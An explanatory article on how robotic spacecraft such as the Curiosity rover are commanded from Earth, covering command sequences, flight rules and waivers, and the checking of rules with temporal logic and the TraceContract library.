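# Flight rules and ground checking of spacecraft commands

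## How a robotic spacecraft is commanded from Earth

A robotic spacecraft is a space vehicle without a crew, such as an orbiter, probe, lander or rover. Flight software on its main computer operates the radios, heaters, motors and instruments, and a team on Earth sends commands to that software by radio. On most missions the team writes the commands in advance, checks them against flight rules (documented limits on how the team may operate the spacecraft), simulates them and approves them before sending them. Much of the public record of this practice comes from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Californian laboratory that runs NASA's Mars rovers. Most of the detail below concerns one of those rovers, Curiosity, which landed in Gale Crater in August 2012.

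### Commands, sequences and clocks

A command is a single instruction that the flight software can execute, and it is the smallest unit of control. It might take a picture, change a stored parameter or switch the spacecraft into a different mode. Operators usually group commands into a sequence, a file that specifies the commands and their timing or order. The spacecraft stores the sequence on board and runs it as a unit. One sequence can contain hundreds of commands, and it can start another sequence, much as a computer program calls a subroutine. Sending commands or sequences to the spacecraft is called uplink, and sending data back to Earth is called downlink.

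Real-time commands run the moment they arrive, while commands in a stored sequence need another rule for when to start. With absolute timing, the command carries a clock reading, and the flight software executes it when the spacecraft's clock reaches that value. NASA's *Chapter 11*, the onboard systems chapter of an introductory guide to space flight, includes an example from the Cassini probe as it passed Jupiter in December 2000. The commands for both cameras and for an ultraviolet spectrometer fall in the same second, three ticks apart on the clock's finer counter. With relative timing, the command carries a delay, which the software counts from some earlier point. According to JPL's *Sequencing Functionality*, operators using F Prime, JPL's flight software framework, can choose either method for each command in a file.

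In event-driven execution, each command starts when the one before it finishes, without reference to a clock. Most of Curiosity's commands work this way, as Denison and Maimone (2025) explain in *Improving Sequence Traceability During Testing and Review for the Mars Science Laboratory* (the Mars Science Laboratory is the mission's formal name).

An operator who sets an activity's start time in advance has to estimate how long the previous activity will last, and if the estimate is too short, the two overlap. Operators therefore plan for the worst case. According to *Command Errors*, an undated engineering document, most activities run close to their best-case duration, so the spacecraft is idle for the rest of the allotted time. Files with absolute times also can't be reused on another day. Event-driven commands avoid both problems, but operators can't predict exactly when the sequence will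 end, and a failed step can stop the steps after it. In F Prime, for example, the whole sequence aborts if any command in it returns a failure, as JPL's *Svc::CmdSequencer Component* specifies.

Mars rover teams have traditionally combined timed and event-driven commands. A master sequence starts the day's blocks of activity on a timetable set on the ground, while the commands inside each block mostly follow events. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the older arrangement, in which the timetable is fixed on Earth with margin built in. Each block ends with a "cleanup" that stops whatever is still running. Suppose the team expects a drive to take 60 minutes and allots 80. If the drive ends on time, the rover is idle for 20 minutes. If the rover is still driving at minute 80, the cleanup stops it so that the photographs due afterwards can go ahead.

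### Why a day's activity goes up at once

Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are. An operator who tried to steer a rover arm live would see each movement at least 3 minutes late, and a command to stop would take at least another 3 minutes to arrive. Denison and Maimone describe a drilling activity on sol 3512 (a sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than Earth's) in which 76 different sequences issued more than 7,500 commands over an hour and three quarters. If the team had waited for a reply to each command, the activity would have taken about a month, even with the shortest round-trip delay of 6 minutes.

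Mission teams must work around limited contact time as well as signal delay. They share the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, the ground stations that communicate with distant spacecraft, and few missions get continuous tracking. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting schedule for Curiosity. The rover receives its instructions in one morning window, then sends data home through Mars orbiters in three to five later windows during the sol. Some of that data reaches Earth too late for the next planning shift.

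The team pays special attention to the decisional pass, the last relay window whose data will arrive in time for planning. The rover must collect the data planners need before that pass, and must do nothing afterwards that makes the data useless. If it drives away after sending pictures of its surroundings, the planners can no longer use them to choose targets. On some dates, the Martian evening falls so late in the Earth working day that the team cannot turn the data into a plan before the next uplink. During these periods, called restricted sols, the team plans for the following uplink and limits what the rover may do in the meantime. Weekends have a similar effect because the team prefers to cover several sols in one shift.

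A missed contact can delay a spacecraft's work by days. NASA's *Sol 1166*, an entry in Curiosity's mission blog, records a weekend when a fault in the Deep Space Network kept the plan from reaching the rover. Curiosity spent those days in a low-activity state called runout, mostly monitoring its environment, and the next plan repeated much of the lost one.

Waiting for decisions from Earth also reduces how much a rover can do on ordinary days. Gaines and colleagues examined three Curiosity campaigns of 19 to 24 sols each and estimated that the rover had enough spare energy and idle waking time for another 62 to 72 hours of work in each campaign, or about two and a half to four hours per sol. They named the rover's reliance on people on Earth to look at data and choose the next step as perhaps the largest cause, ahead of difficult terrain. The sample was small and included driving and remote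 sensing but no drilling campaigns, and operations have become faster since. Still, the estimate gives a sense of how much working time is lost when people on Earth choose each step.

### A planning day for Curiosity

At the start of the daily shift, the team uses data from the rover to assess its state and how the last plan went. The team then takes up a skeleton plan prepared by a separate group that looks about a week or two ahead. The skeleton gives the main objectives, the communication windows and rough allowances of energy, time and data. Scientists and engineers fill it in with specific activities for the next one to three sols, and specialists turn those activities into sequences. All this takes the uplink team 6 to 8 hours, according to Denison and Maimone.

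An average Curiosity plan uses 98 sequences, of which 36 are unique to that plan and 62 are reused. For example, the rover's navigation camera takes photographs after a drive, and the team can write that sequence once, leave it on board and call it by name whenever a drive ends. A request to resend lost data is different every time, so the team has to write a new sequence for it. Reuse saves uplink capacity and reduces the team's work. By the time of Denison and Maimone's paper, more than 4,300 sols into the mission, Curiosity had executed over 76,000 unique sequences, or nearly 18 per sol.

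Each operator writes sequences locally and then "delivers" them to a shared database. Delivery freezes the contents. Anyone who changes a delivered sequence must give it a new version number, so that the team knows which version it is discussing. Riskier or more complicated work, such as a new way of drilling, does not fit into one shift and needs longer testing and approval before it can be included in a daily plan.

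Late in the shift, one engineer merges the sequences from all the teams into a single file, which still contains readable commands and comments. Software at JPL then compiles this file into binary files that the rover can execute and adds header information for the rover to check. These binary files are the main product of the planning day. Ground staff package them into radio frames, and a Deep Space Network station typically transmits them straight to the rover's high-gain antenna in the Martian morning, when the rover is scheduled to listen.

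Curiosity checks the commands it receives. A circuit card in the radio system tests each frame for errors and confirms that the message is for this spacecraft. The flight software then checks each file's header before storing the sequence in memory that survives a loss of power. It also computes a checksum, a short number derived from the commands and their arguments, and reports it to Earth so the team can confirm exactly which text the rover holds. These checks catch damaged or misaddressed files, but an intact sequence of unwise commands would pass all of them, so the effects of the commands have to be judged separately.

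### Who writes, who checks and who decides when

Even a careful plan can go wrong while Earth is out of touch, so spacecraft carry fault protection, onboard software that monitors the spacecraft for signs of trouble and responds without waiting for Earth. NASA's *Fault Protection* describes its general-purpose response, safe mode, in which the spacecraft ends its stored sequence, turns off non-essential equipment, and stays in a state that protects the hardware and keeps a radio link open.

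Fault protection gives the spacecraft some authority, meaning that it may take certain actions without a person approving each one. A simple example is the command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs down to zero, perhaps after a week of silence, the software treats the silence as a fault in the receiving chain and switches to backup hardware. Engineers approved this response in general, possibly years earlier, but nobody approves the individual switch when it happens.

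Writing a command, checking it, and deciding when it runs are separate kinds of authority, though they are easily confused. Software can take over any one of them while people keep the others.

Software has long written spacecraft commands. *SEQ_GEN*, a mid-1990s paper by Salcedo and Starbird, describes a JPL program that expands a person's request for an activity, such as a maneuver, into time-ordered spacecraft commands. The program predicts the effects on the spacecraft and flags conflicts and rule violations. The person edits the requests until the result looks right, and then the program writes the command file. The operator may not have typed most of the commands, but this gives the spacecraft no additional authority because the whole process takes place on Earth before uplink.

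A person who approves a sequence for reuse may have examined it months before a given run, when the spacecraft was in a different condition. *Command Errors* recommends that each such approval state the conditions under which the file is safe to use. A later run then counts as reviewed only if somebody notices that those conditions still hold. Here, prior review means a person's examination of the specific commands before they run, which is stricter than having approved the file earlier.

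Of the decisions involved in commanding a spacecraft, timing has moved furthest from people on Earth to the spacecraft itself. People choose when each command runs if they use absolute times, but with event-driven execution they choose only the order, and onboard events trigger each command. Since October 2023, software on the Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, has chosen when activities start, although people still write the sequences and approve the plan file before it is sent.

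Software wrote commands on the ground decades ago, and fault protection on the Voyager probes, launched in 1977, already acted on its own. JPL has been slow to accept combining the two in onboard software that generates commands during normal operations, after the last human check. Hazelrig and colleagues recount that engineers proposed an onboard scheduler for the Spirit and Opportunity rovers in 2007 and did not get approval, and that the Curiosity project evaluated one and left it out. Pressure for change has also come from within JPL. In an abstract on JPL's *Publications* page for its Mission Data System, engineers wrote that current missions were straining the "time-honored paradigm" of time-based sequencing.

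Ground teams that review commands before sending them are reluctant to use software that generates commands on board, partly because it is harder to check. A fixed sequence has a fairly small set of outcomes to think through. If the spacecraft can choose among activities, *Command Errors* observes, the ground team has to simulate a representative range of its choices and still answer for whether the result matches what the operators wanted. But ground teams already do similarly hard work with simulators and test hardware, and they already trust fault protection to interrupt anything they send, so the difficulty of checking may not fully explain their reluctance.

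## What a flight rule is, where it comes from and when it is waived

A flight rule consists of a limit, the reason for it, and a grade for how serious a violation would be. Systems engineers write the rules, usually in a spreadsheet or database with the same fields for every entry.

### One rule in full

*Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, by Barringer, Havelund and colleagues, reproduces a flight rule that protects a spacecraft's radio transmissions. The spacecraft sends data in the Ka band, a range of high radio frequencies. A modulator puts the data onto the radio signal, and a traveling wave tube amplifier (TWTA), which has to warm up first, strengthens the signal before it reaches the antenna.

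| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Ka-Band TWTA Turn-on |
| Description | Turn on the amplifier 300 seconds before the Ka modulator |
| Rationale | The amplifier needs 300 seconds to warm up |
| Implementation | Operations procedures; a rule in the ground system |
| System | Communications |
| Severity class | B: a violation would lose or degrade data that the mission needs for full success, but the mission would still meet its minimum criteria |
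| Mission phase | All |

Each entry also has an identifier, so that other mission documents can refer to it.

The description is easy to test against a command file because it consists of two commands and a delay. Taken literally, though, it requires exactly 300 seconds, so a sequence with a ten-minute delay would break the rule. The rationale shows that the engineers meant at least 300 seconds. Anyone who turns the rule into code or decides whether an exception is safe needs the rationale as much as the description.

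The severity class grades how serious the consequence of breaking the rule would be, regardless of how likely that consequence is. Barringer and colleagues describe a range from "safety/mission critical" down to "preferred procedure", so a rule database can include preferences as well as critical rules.

Engineers also choose how to enforce each rule. They can build the check into the flight software, write it into a procedure as a step or a warning, set an alarm limit in the command and telemetry database (telemetry is the data a spacecraft sends back about its own condition), or program the ground software to check for violations. For the amplifier rule they chose both a procedure and a ground software check, so that if one failed, the other could still enforce the rule.

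### Rules for two Mars rovers

Rules for a rover have to cover more moving parts. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) summarizes some of the rules for Spirit and Opportunity, the twin Mars Exploration Rovers that landed in January 2004. The project's full spreadsheet of rules was too long to include.

| Rule | What could happen if the team broke it |
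|---|---|
| Keep the battery at least 40% charged until day 30 on the surface, and at least 20% charged after that | At low charge the rover cuts power to everything except its clock and may lose control of its temperature |
| Warm motors and instruments to −55 °C before use | Drive motors run more slowly, without damage; cold can damage some instruments |
| Keep the arm stowed whenever the wheels or steering motors move | The arm or its instruments could hit the ground |
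| Point the panoramic cameras straight down when they are idle | Dust settles on the optics and permanently harms the calibration |
| Use no science instruments while the rock abrasion tool is grinding | Dust contaminates the instruments |

A team that drives with cold motors loses some time and can warm them properly the next day, but a team that leaves the cameras exposed can't get the original calibration back. Hayden and Tumer similarly distinguish between "hard" critical events, whose failure is irreversible, and "soft" ones, from which a mission may recover. The amplifier rule's class B covers both lost and degraded data, so someone considering an exception would still need to ask whether the team could repeat the transmission.

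The battery rule becomes less strict after a month. Hayden and Tumer link its limits to uncertainty about dust on the solar panels and in the atmosphere.

Another flight rule requires the rover's arm to stay still after any drive until the flight team has verified that the arm has enough clearance for its next move, allowing for uncertainty about where the rover stopped. The rover therefore can't drive up to a rock and reach for it on the same set of instructions. Someone on Earth has to look at the data first, which can delay the reach by a sol on a mission that plans once a day.

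Hayden and Tumer title their Appendix C as the rovers' flight rules, but the slides it reproduces, from a June 2001 review of the flight software, describe what the rover itself should do when two activities conflict. Engineers listed 20 kinds of behavior, such as driving, moving the arm and communicating with Earth. For each of the 400 combinations, they decided how the software should respond if a command requested one behavior while the other was under way.

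If a command to move the arm arrived during a drive, the software would reject it and block later arm movements too. If the rover was due to communicate through its high-gain antenna, the software would stop the drive, block further driving and begin communicating. The software would treat a second drive command during a drive as a danger, stop the current drive and refuse the new one. The rover could take a photograph while driving if the camera didn't need to move. Two spectrometers that shared an electronic interface would take turns. These design decisions date from more than two years before landing, and the software that flew may have differed.

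The slides and the rule table both cover the arm. The ground team has a rule against driving with the arm out, and the software is designed to block arm movement during a drive. If a planner overlooked the rule, the software might still prevent some of the damage.

### How flight rules differ from other limits

Missions also limit what a spacecraft does through design requirements, procedures, schedules and fault protection. Distinguishing these from flight rules matters because a mission changes each one through a different process.

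A flight rule applies to the people who operate a spacecraft, while a design requirement applies to the people who build it. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center also uses the word "rule" in its handbook of design standards. One of those rules requires builders to verify that sensors, switches and mechanisms face the right way, which operators could not do after launch. On the Genesis probe, workers had installed the gravity switches for the parachute backwards, and the returning craft crashed.

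Some flight rules look more like performance requirements. One of the rules that Barringer and colleagues collected from three NASA lunar missions requires the spacecraft to turn from any orientation to face the Sun within 30 minutes and then hold that position. Operators can't make a spacecraft turn faster than it was built to, but the rule is a useful operating limit if the team uses the 30-minute figure to check whether a command sequence allows enough time for the turn.

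A procedure gives the steps for a task, while a flight rule limits every procedure that uses the same equipment. Hayden and Tumer define flight rules as a type of procedure, but they separate the two in an example. When a Space Shuttle approached the International Space Station, exhaust from its thrusters could damage the station's solar arrays. The response was a procedural step to turn the arrays away, a flight rule to verify that they had turned, and training for the crew to check them before coming within 400 feet.

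A command approval checklist from IBEX (2020), a NASA satellite mission that studies the outer boundary of the solar system, is a more borderline case. In one step, a reviewer confirms that a set of instrument commands ends an hour and a half before another command enables the thrusters. In another, the reviewer confirms that a housekeeping command runs an hour before the thrusters. Like the amplifier rule, both steps consist of commands and a delay, but they are accompanied only by a date and initials, with no rationale or severity. If the IBEX engineers also keep the limits in a rule database, they use the checklist to enforce them. If they don't, someone shortening the checklist could delete a limit without knowing what it protected.

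Planning constraints concern how planners arrange a day. Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues, in *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*, give an example from human spaceflight. A flight rule requires the space station's crew to turn off amateur radios during spacewalks, because the transmissions can interfere with the spacewalkers' communications. A separate planning constraint has planners reserve five minutes beforehand for switching off two radio sets. The crew could obey the flight rule without the reserved time, but the planners give flight safety as the reason for it and cite the flight rule as a source. The planning constraint also covers Russian vehicle events, which the flight rule doesn't mention.

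Fault protection can enforce the same limit as a flight rule, but only after the spacecraft has started to approach it. Barringer and colleagues give "an instrument is never to be pointed into the sun" as an example of a flight rule. Goddard's Earth Observing One satellite (EO-1) had an onboard monitor for a similar hazard, and its flight software put it into safe mode if its main axis came within 30 degrees of the Sun. A ground check would catch a bad pointing command before it was sent, when the team could fix it by editing a file. The monitor would catch mistakes the ground team missed, as well as hardware faults that can't be found by reviewing commands, but it would interrupt the satellite's work each time it triggered.

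### Where the rules come from

According to JPL's *FRESH*, the documentation for a program that checks sequences, many flight rules come from problems that developers found but did not fully fix before flight, design quirks that the project accepted "as is", and other ways in which the team does not want to operate the spacecraft. Some rules prevent failures seen in testing, and others keep operations efficient.

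A project that finds a fault late in testing can repair it, which may mean repeating tests, or write a rule that avoids it. Writing the rule takes very little work before launch, but the operations team then has to check every sequence against it for the rest of the mission. A project short of time has an obvious reason to write the rule, even when a repair would take less work over the whole mission.

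Barreiro and colleagues describe a similar category in human spaceflight, called workarounds. These constraints deal with differences between how a system should behave and how it does behave, because of software bugs, hardware anomalies or design defects. The paper lists the other sources of constraints as well:

- Hazard reports describe a danger and the controls against it. The radio rule cites one from February 2005, which required the crew to switch off a transmitter on the Russian part of the station during spacewalks.
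- Engineering analysis puts numbers on a problem. For the same rule, engineers calculated that amateur radio could degrade the voice link to Russian spacesuits by up to 47.2 decibels, a factor of about 50,000 in power.
- Contractors' documents set out what the spacecraft can do and the limits within which the builder has certified it.
- Flight controllers and crews contribute experience from training, technical meetings and earlier missions.

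One rule can have several sources. The restriction on one radio came from the hazard report, and its extension to a second came from the engineering analysis.

Robotic rules often seem to come from the same sources, although the published versions don't always identify them. One of the lunar rules forbids operators to power on an instrument if any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C, which resembles a manufacturer's limit. Another caps stored commands at five per second, a limit that Barringer and colleagues attribute to the speed of the onboard processor.

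According to JPL, a single mission has hundreds to thousands of flight rules. The International Space Station, which has a crew and visiting vehicles, has a similar number. For a typical six-month period, Barreiro and colleagues count about 1,000 generic flight rules, which apply to every flight, and 100 flight-specific ones. The station team also manages about 300 planning rules and 100 crew scheduling constraints, for a total of roughly 1,500. Most rules don't apply to a particular day's commands, but a person or program still has to determine which ones do.

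### From draft to retirement

Barreiro and colleagues describe how a rule goes from draft to retirement in human spaceflight, which involves more paperwork than most robotic missions. One person or a small group drafts the rule, either from scratch or by copying one from a completed mission. The rule then becomes open, meaning it is ready for wider review. Flight controllers, program managers, safety staff, engineers and international partners comment on it, and the rule's writers merge the versions by hand. Once the reviewers approve the rule, the team places it under configuration control, so any further edit needs a formal change request. Retired rules stay in an archive for reference, but operators may no longer use them.

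Rules keep changing after approval, because a correct rule may become out of date as equipment ages, new hardware arrives and operators learn from experience. For example, Hayden and Tumer reprint a Shuttle docking rule with bracketed codes after many of its sentences. The codes appear to combine dates with change numbers, and the dates run from November 2000 to December 2002.

Conflicts often arise because different groups maintain related limits separately. One group may revise a flight rule while another leaves the matching planning constraint unchanged. Flight controllers also set up their planning and monitoring software by hand from the approved rules, so the software can contain a third version of the limit. Barreiro and colleagues report that teams often catch these inconsistencies late.

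They proposed a program called ConFRM (Constraint and Flight Rule Management) as a remedy. It would hold the rules in one database and link each rule to related rules and to the hazard reports and telemetry behind it. If an engineer changed a telemetry item, the program would list every rule that depended on it. It would also flag unfinished limits and compare rules that apply in the same mission phase. Where limits were written mathematically, it could detect a combination that no plan could satisfy, such as a minimum wait of 300 seconds and a maximum of 200.

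The developers had prototyped each feature but not yet combined them all, and they planned to deliver a preliminary version in September 2010. The paper documents the problem better than the solution because it contains no measurements of errors or working time saved.

Barreiro and colleagues also found that rule documents often omit the context behind a rule, including each party's full reasons for it. Without that context, staff have trouble reassessing the rule when conditions change. For example, one rule required the Shuttle to break away from a flyaround of the space station if the crew's last handheld laser rangefinder failed. The text gives the reason the crew needed accurate distances, but the only basis it gives for the breakaway is an agreement at a panel meeting on March 10, 1998. Anyone who wanted to relax that instruction would have to find out why the panel agreed to it.

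This gives teams a reason to add rules more readily than they remove them. Someone who proposes a rule can point to a particular fault or hazard, while someone who proposes to delete one has to show that the hazard has gone, often without the original analysis, and would share the blame if it returned. Keeping the rule adds a little work to every planning cycle, spread across many people. The habit of starting from a previous mission's rules adds to the effect, because the old rules stay unless somebody objects. Checking software may too, since keeping a rule seems to take no work when a program can check it in an instant.

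Those incentives exist, but neither JPL nor Barreiro and colleagues publish figures for how many rules missions add and remove each year, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. Some rule writers avoid the problem by setting an end date. The rovers' 40% battery limit lapsed after day 30 without anyone arguing for its removal. Shuttle and station rules state the flights to which they apply. The docking rule's section on solar arrays covers a fixed range of assembly flights, but other entries in the same rule books apply to all flights.

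### Waivers, violations and rules that do not apply

A waiver is a recorded, approved decision to break a flight rule in a stated case. If a sequence turns on the Ka modulator only 240 seconds after the amplifier, and a checking program flags it under the amplifier rule, the team has to record a ruling on the flag, called a disposition.

If the command is part of a test that sends nothing through the amplifier, the team can decide that the rule does not apply. If the amplifier has been running since an earlier transmission, it is already warm and the sequence satisfies the rule's purpose, even if the checker can't detect that. Otherwise the team can delay the modulator command by a minute or ask for a waiver. An approver who grants the waiver accepts 240 seconds of warm-up for this transmission and the risk to its data. Sending the same sequence without that approval is a violation. The physical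 risk to the spacecraft is the same either way, but with a waiver somebody has judged the risk and taken responsibility for it.

According to Hayden and Tumer, in 2005 the operations team manager at JPL approved the sequences for critical events, such as entering orbit or landing, and any flight rule waivers those sequences needed. Approval came after reviews and a test of the sequence on flight-like hardware, so the manager should have been able to see the effect of a waiver before accepting it. A project may delegate routine waivers differently.

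NASA also uses the word waiver for exceptions to its management and engineering requirements. Under NASA's *SMA Guidelines and Requirements*, robotic planetary projects that can't meet a safety and mission assurance requirement have to submit a deviation or waiver to the program office. Hayden and Tumer report that JPL projects request a waiver when they can't eliminate a single point of failure from a design. Such a design exception may last for the spacecraft's whole life, whereas a flight rule waiver covers a particular activity, and the rule applies again afterwards.

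The reasoning behind requirement waivers is still useful for flight rules. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explains that the organization that set a requirement understands its purpose best and is therefore best placed to judge a waiver request. NASA also requires notice to the next level up, because somebody there may be relying on the requirement for another purpose. For example, a thermal engineer may write a flight rule limiting heater use, and the power team may later base its energy estimates on that limit. If only the thermal engineer considers the waiver, the power team could remain unaware of the change until the battery runs low.

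A waiver's record has to identify the rule and the version of the sequence so that later readers can understand it. It should also state why the team considers the risk acceptable, who approved the waiver and when it ends. The reason needs the most care, because other engineers must be able to check it. For example, they can check the claim that "the amplifier is still warm from the previous pass", which is true only for a while, but "low risk" is too vague to test.

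Public documents rarely mention granted waivers of flight rules for robotic spacecraft. A planning summary that NASA archived for one part of the Cassini probe's orbits around Saturn records that the Sun's position affected the observations planned just before closest approach, and that planners dealt with this through instrument pointing, with "no constraint management or flight rule waivers". The phrase suggests that planners considered waivers a normal thing to report, though it doesn't show how often they needed one.

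EO-1 offers a fuller example of a team setting aside a limit, although Hayden and Tumer do not call it a waiver. One onboard monitor responded when the satellite began to turn toward the Sun with its instrument covers open, because sunlight would damage the instruments. The same turn was safe in the Earth's shadow, so when operators needed to make it there, they disabled the monitor and enabled it again afterward. This procedure had the main parts of a waiver, which are a limit, a case where the reason for the limit does not apply, a human decision and an end point.

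Disabling an onboard monitor is riskier than waiving only a ground check, which leaves the onboard protection in place. If the maneuver ran late and the satellite left the shadow, or if the operators forgot to restore the monitor, the instruments would have no automatic protection.

### What repeated waivers mean

If a team keeps waiving the same rule, the rule may be badly written, or the team may have stopped taking it seriously. NASA's guidance on requirements allows for the first explanation, since a waiver request gives the requirement's owner feedback that can help show whether the requirement needs reassessment. The EO-1 monitor also fits the first explanation. Its logic lacked a condition for the Earth's shadow, so the same safe maneuver would trip it every time. A more exact monitor would not need an operator to switch it off. Similarly, Hayden and Tumer report that when EO-1 monitors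 often gave false alarms, operators could disable them until engineers sent up a software correction.

Sticking to a bad limit can also do harm. The table of mishaps in Hayden and Tumer's report includes the NEAR spacecraft's attempt to enter orbit around the asteroid Eros. The ordinary jolt of engine start-up exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration that engineers had set too low, and fault protection software aborted the burn. The script for aborted burns was missing a command, so the spacecraft then tumbled and fired its thrusters thousands of times, wasting fuel. This limit was in onboard software, but an overly strict flight rule could likewise push a team on the ground into a less familiar and riskier course of action.

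Those who suspect that discipline is eroding also have a good argument, because an uneventful waiver is weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary. If breaking a certain rule carries a 1% chance of destroying an instrument each time, a team that breaks it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no damage. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten harmless waivers rule out only a chance of damage above about 26% per attempt. A team learns very little about a rare failure from ten successes, but if it relaxes after them, the next request will probably be easier to approve.

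The recorded reasons for waivers are a better guide than the number of waivers. If every request cites the same physical fact, such as an amplifier that was already warm, the rule probably lacks a condition, and its owner should add one. If requests start citing earlier waivers, or if the margin shrinks from 280 seconds to 240 to 200 without new analysis, the team is treating past luck as evidence of safety. A cluster of waivers may be justified and temporary when a sound rule conflicts with an unusually demanding period of operations.

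It also helps to know how often the rule applied. A rule waived all five times it applied probably no longer fits the way the team operates the spacecraft, while one waived five times in 500 is probably sound with occasional exceptions. A log of waivers alone can't distinguish these cases, so the team would also need to record the times it followed the rule.

Some rule writers try to reduce the need for waivers by putting exceptions in the rule itself. Under the Shuttle rule on docking sensors, the crew had to abandon an approach if a required sensor failed and might be recoverable. If the crew could not recover it, the team could consider continuing, though the rule's writers stated that this raised the risk of overloading the station's structure. Writing the exception in advance gives engineers time to analyze it without the pressure of a live decision. But a team that uses the exception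 is following the rule, so a count of waivers would not show how often the team had accepted the extra risk.

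## Writing flight rules in temporal logic

Someone has to translate a flight rule into code before a program can check it. According to Barringer and colleagues, systems engineers on NASA missions usually write the rule in prose, software developers turn it into a program, and both groups then verify that the program does what the engineers meant. Verification is awkward because the engineers may not read the programming language and the developers may not know why the rule exists. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, is meant to give them a version of the rule that both groups can read and a computer can run.

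### Between the sentence and the program

One of the rules that Barringer and colleagues collected forbids firing the main thrusters in fine point mode, in which the spacecraft holds its direction very steadily, for example to collect science data. They include a checker for this rule in MATLAB, a numerical language that past missions have used for such checks. The program goes through the commands in order, keeps track of the last mode set, and reports any thruster command that comes while that mode is fine point. It takes about 40 lines, many of which only assemble the report.

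The loop in the printed program mistakenly stops one command short of the end of the log, so it would miss a thruster firing in the last position. The program also assumes that the spacecraft is not already in fine point mode when the sequence starts. Barringer and colleagues mention neither problem, and a mission's own version may have had neither. But a propulsion engineer checking whether these 40 lines match a 12-word sentence could easily overlook both.

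Engineers testing Curiosity's flight software had similar trouble. According to *An Entry Point for Formal Methods* (2010), their scripts mixed test inputs, telemetry gathering and evaluation of results. Other test engineers found the scripts hard to read, as did developers trying to work out what the software was supposed to do.

*Spacecraft command verification* describes checking by hand as slow and error-prone, and reports on a rule-based checker that developers built for the aerospace company TRW in three months. Conventional software had been estimated to take 36 person-months, but that is labor rather than elapsed time, so the real saving is unclear. At JPL, Horvath, Alkalaj and colleagues (1994), in *Automated Constraint Checking of Spacecraft Command Sequences*, defined an environment in which operations staff would write the rules and the underlying spacecraft models themselves,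 without a programmer.

### Traces and operators

A trace is a list of events in time order. If a sequence has no branches and every command has a clock reading, it is already a trace, and a program can check it without running anything. Temporal logic describes a trace with formulas built from a few operators, and each formula is true or false at a given moment.

| Operator | True at a given moment if |
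|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later moment |
| once p | p holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| p since q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every moment after that |

A time bound restricts the period an operator covers, as in "eventually, within 30 minutes" or "once, at least 300 seconds ago". Most flight rules about commands have the form "always (A → B)", which means that whenever A happens, B must be true at that moment.

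Formulas can fail in two ways, and Barringer and colleagues show both on a trace of four events. The ground commands a spacecraft to stop driving and then to take a picture, and the spacecraft then reports twice that it has stopped driving. One rule says that no command may succeed twice unless the ground has sent it again. The second report breaks this rule immediately, and no later event could undo the violation, which makes it a safety violation. The other rule says that every command must eventually succeed. The picture command never does, but the checker can't know this until the trace ends, because a success report might still arrive. This is a liveness violation. If the rule instead requires success within 30 minutes, a checker can report the failure in the 31st minute, without waiting for the trace to end.

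### The amplifier rule as a formula

The Ka-band amplifier rule can mean waiting exactly 300 seconds or at least 300 seconds before the modulator is turned on, and each reading gives a different formula. The rule also doesn't cover an amplifier that turns off again during the wait.

In this hypothetical trace, the amplifier turns on at 0 seconds, off at 200 and on again at 250. The modulator turns on at 310.

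| Reading | Formula | Result on this trace |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 300 seconds | always (modulator on → once, exactly 300 s ago, amplifier on) | Violation |
| At least 300 seconds | always (modulator on → once, at least 300 s ago, amplifier on) | No violation |
| At least 300 seconds without a break | always (modulator on → no amplifier off since, at least 300 s ago, amplifier on) | Violation |

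At 310 seconds, "at least 300 seconds ago" means any time up to second 10. The amplifier went on at second 0, so the trace satisfies the middle formula, even though the amplifier has been running for only a minute after a 50-second break. The last formula also requires that nobody has switched the amplifier off since that switch-on. The trace violates it because the amplifier was switched off at second 200, and the switch-on at second 250 is too recent to count. The first formula correctly rejects the trace, but only because there was no switch-on at second 10. It would also reject a ten-minute warm-up.

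The rule exists because the amplifier needs time to warm up, which favors the last formula. But that reason doesn't establish how far the tube cools in 50 seconds, and a thermal engineer might accept a shorter second warm-up. Writing the formula raises this question, which is easy to miss in the prose rule.

Barringer and colleagues formalized the rule as a state machine, a set of named conditions and the events that lead from one to another. In the starting state, any command to turn on the modulator is an error. Turning on the amplifier moves the machine to a second state, which stores the time. In that state, turning on the modulator too soon is an error, and turning off the amplifier returns the machine to the starting state. On the illustrative trace, the machine stores 0, returns to the starting state at 200, stores 250, and reports an error at 310 because the amplifier has been on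 for only 60 seconds. The "since" formula gives the same result.

Barringer and colleagues explain that the modulator has to wait "at least 300 seconds", but their code defines "within 300 seconds" to include 300 itself. A team that waited exactly 300 seconds would therefore follow the flight rule and still get an error. Changing a single character would fix this.

### Command rules in TraceContract

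The notation they used, TraceContract, is a library for Scala, a general-purpose programming language. A user writes a monitor for each rule and passes the commands to it one at a time. After each command, the library rewrites the rule's formula to describe what the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the result is "false", it reports an error and prints the events responsible. A transition takes one line, such as `case COMMAND("TURNON", "KA", _, _) => error` for the modulator in the starting state, where the underscores stand for values that don't matter.

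An "always" state stays active for the whole trace. A plain state waits for a matching event, and a "hot" state also waits but fails if the trace ends before one occurs. A "weak" state fails if the next event is not on its list.

The thruster rule takes about a dozen lines in this notation. When a command sets fine point mode, the monitor enters a state in which firing the main thrusters is an error, and it leaves that state when another command changes the mode. Barringer and colleagues concede that the comparison with the MATLAB version isn't quite fair, because the library does the counting and printing that the MATLAB program must spell out. The library also contains the loop, so nobody has to rewrite it for each rule.

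Another rule limits stored commands to five per second. The monitor starts a new count at every stored command and reports an error if any count reaches six within a second. It therefore catches bursts that fixed one-second counting periods would split in two. The one-second window includes its endpoint, so the monitor also flags six commands spaced exactly a fifth of a second apart, although their rate is five per second.

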